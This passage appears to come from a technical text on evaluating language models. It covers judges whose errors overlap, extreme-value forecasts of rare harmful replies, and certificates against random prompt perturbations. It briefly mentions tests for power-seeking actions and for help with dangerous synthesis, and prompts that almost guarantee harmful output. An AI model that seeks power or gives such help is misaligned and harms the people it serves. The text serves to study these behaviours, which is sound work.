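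Judges do worse when they share the errors of the language model they evaluate. If half of the judge's mistakes in the example fall on questions that the language model also gets wrong, the best possible correction still needs about 800 labels. The errors of two language models trained on similar text could easily overlap this much.

The limit disappears if the judge is clearly better than the model it evaluates. In the same example, a judge that is right on 99% of questions and shares no errors with the model would cut the number of labels needed about tenfold. Fogliato and colleagues worked in this setting, using a larger network to predict the errors of a smaller one. A judge is therefore most useful for evaluating weaker systems, and least useful for a new system that may be better than every available judge.

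### Rare behaviours at deployment scale

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful replies, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate at no more than 0.69%, with 99.9% confidence. A rate of 0.69% would still mean about 6,900 harmful replies per million prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by using its elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a harmful reply. A language model usually picks its words at random according to computed probabilities, so even a prompt that has only ever produced harmless replies has some probability of producing a harmful one. One can compute the probability of a specific harmful text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words,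 even if the result is too small to observe, but one has to estimate the probability of a broader behaviour from repeated replies. Like the score differences that Webb and colleagues use for images, these probabilities show how close each prompt came to failure.

The forecast depends on an assumption about the most dangerous prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail eventually takes a simple form. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line. This amounts to saying that the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at least p is about

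A · (−ln p)^k,

where A and k are constants. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test sample and extend it to the point where the share is one in n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts.

For example, suppose that the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability p of e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, and that k is 10. For the worst of a million prompts, −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1,000^(1/10), or about 2, to about 5. The forecast for p is therefore about 0.7%, about 150 times the highest value in the test.

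Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions. They could predict when behaviours would emerge with up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This is strong evidence that the tail is often regular enough for useful forecasts, and no pass-or-fail test could have given the same warning from the same sample. But forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, far beyond that range.

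Individual forecasts can also be very inaccurate. With only ten points in the tail, even an efficient estimate of k has a standard error of roughly 30%. In the example, a k of 7 would raise the forecast from 0.7% to 2.4%, and a k of 13 would lower it to 0.3%. An error of this size may be tolerable for deciding whether a behaviour will appear at all.

A more serious problem arises if the rarest prompts don't follow the straight line. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes a harmful reply almost certain. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a million prompts from users would include about ten. The other prompts could still fit the line perfectly and give a reassuring but wrong forecast. The ten-pixel network has the same problem. The forecast is also reliable only if the test prompts resemble those of real users, including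 users who try to get harmful replies.

### Certificates for changes to a prompt

Small changes to a prompt that a human reader would hardly notice, such as a typing error or a different layout, can change a language model's answer. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive certificates against such changes when they are random. They study classification tasks in which the first generated token (a word or part of a word) gives the label, so the token scores play the same role as the label scores in an image classifier.

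Let M(x) be one score for prompt x, and let δ be a random change to the numbers that represent the prompt. Their certificate limits how far the score can move, for m given prompts at once. If each of the n components of δ is independent and at most c in size, and if M changes by at most γ times the distance its input moves, then with probability at least 1 − φ no score moves by more than

C + c · γ · √(2n · ln(2m/φ)).

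Here C is an upper limit on the average shift that the random changes cause. The second term limits the fluctuation around that average and follows from a standard inequality for functions of many independent variables. If a prompt's score differs from the decision threshold by more than this total, its label stays the same.

The speed limit γ is hard to obtain for a large language model, and some parts of the model may not have one. A second formula replaces the fluctuation term with √(V · m/φ), where V is an upper limit on the variance of the shift. This formula applies to any function with finite variance, but it is much looser. For a single prompt and φ = 0.01, the new term is ten standard deviations. Certifying 200 prompts together multiplies this term by 14, while the fluctuation term in the first formula grows by only 41%.

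Both formulas take C and V as known. An evaluator who estimates them from a sample of changed prompts also needs to give a confidence statement for the estimates, as DeepPAC does for its margin. An engineer can also reduce the average shift. Zhou and colleagues do so by subtracting a constant from the score, which helps on some tasks but not others.

A per-example certificate covers one fixed prompt under the chosen random changes. Zhou and colleagues use two kinds of change. One alters the format of the prompt template, and the other inserts typing errors, invisible or look-alike characters and markup. A certificate for typing errors gives no bound for a new format, and neither kind of certificate covers wording that a person finds by searching for what works best. Zhou and colleagues drew 200 changes for each example. If the label stayed the same under all 200, a pass-or-fail test would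 rule out, with 99.9% confidence, a failure rate above 3.4% for that prompt and that kind of change. This test does not need C, γ or V.

A population certificate covers new prompts as well as new changes, so its test distribution includes the task's questions. Zhou and colleagues set aside 30 of each task's 200 examples for this purpose. Testing each with 200 changes gives 6,000 runs but only 30 independent questions. Even if all 30 passed, the binomial bound would show only that the failure rate among new questions is at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Zhou and colleagues also selected the tasks, keeping only those on which random changes lowered performance by more than 1% and the language model scored at least 70% on unchanged prompts, so a certificate for one of these tasks can't be carried over to language tasks in general.
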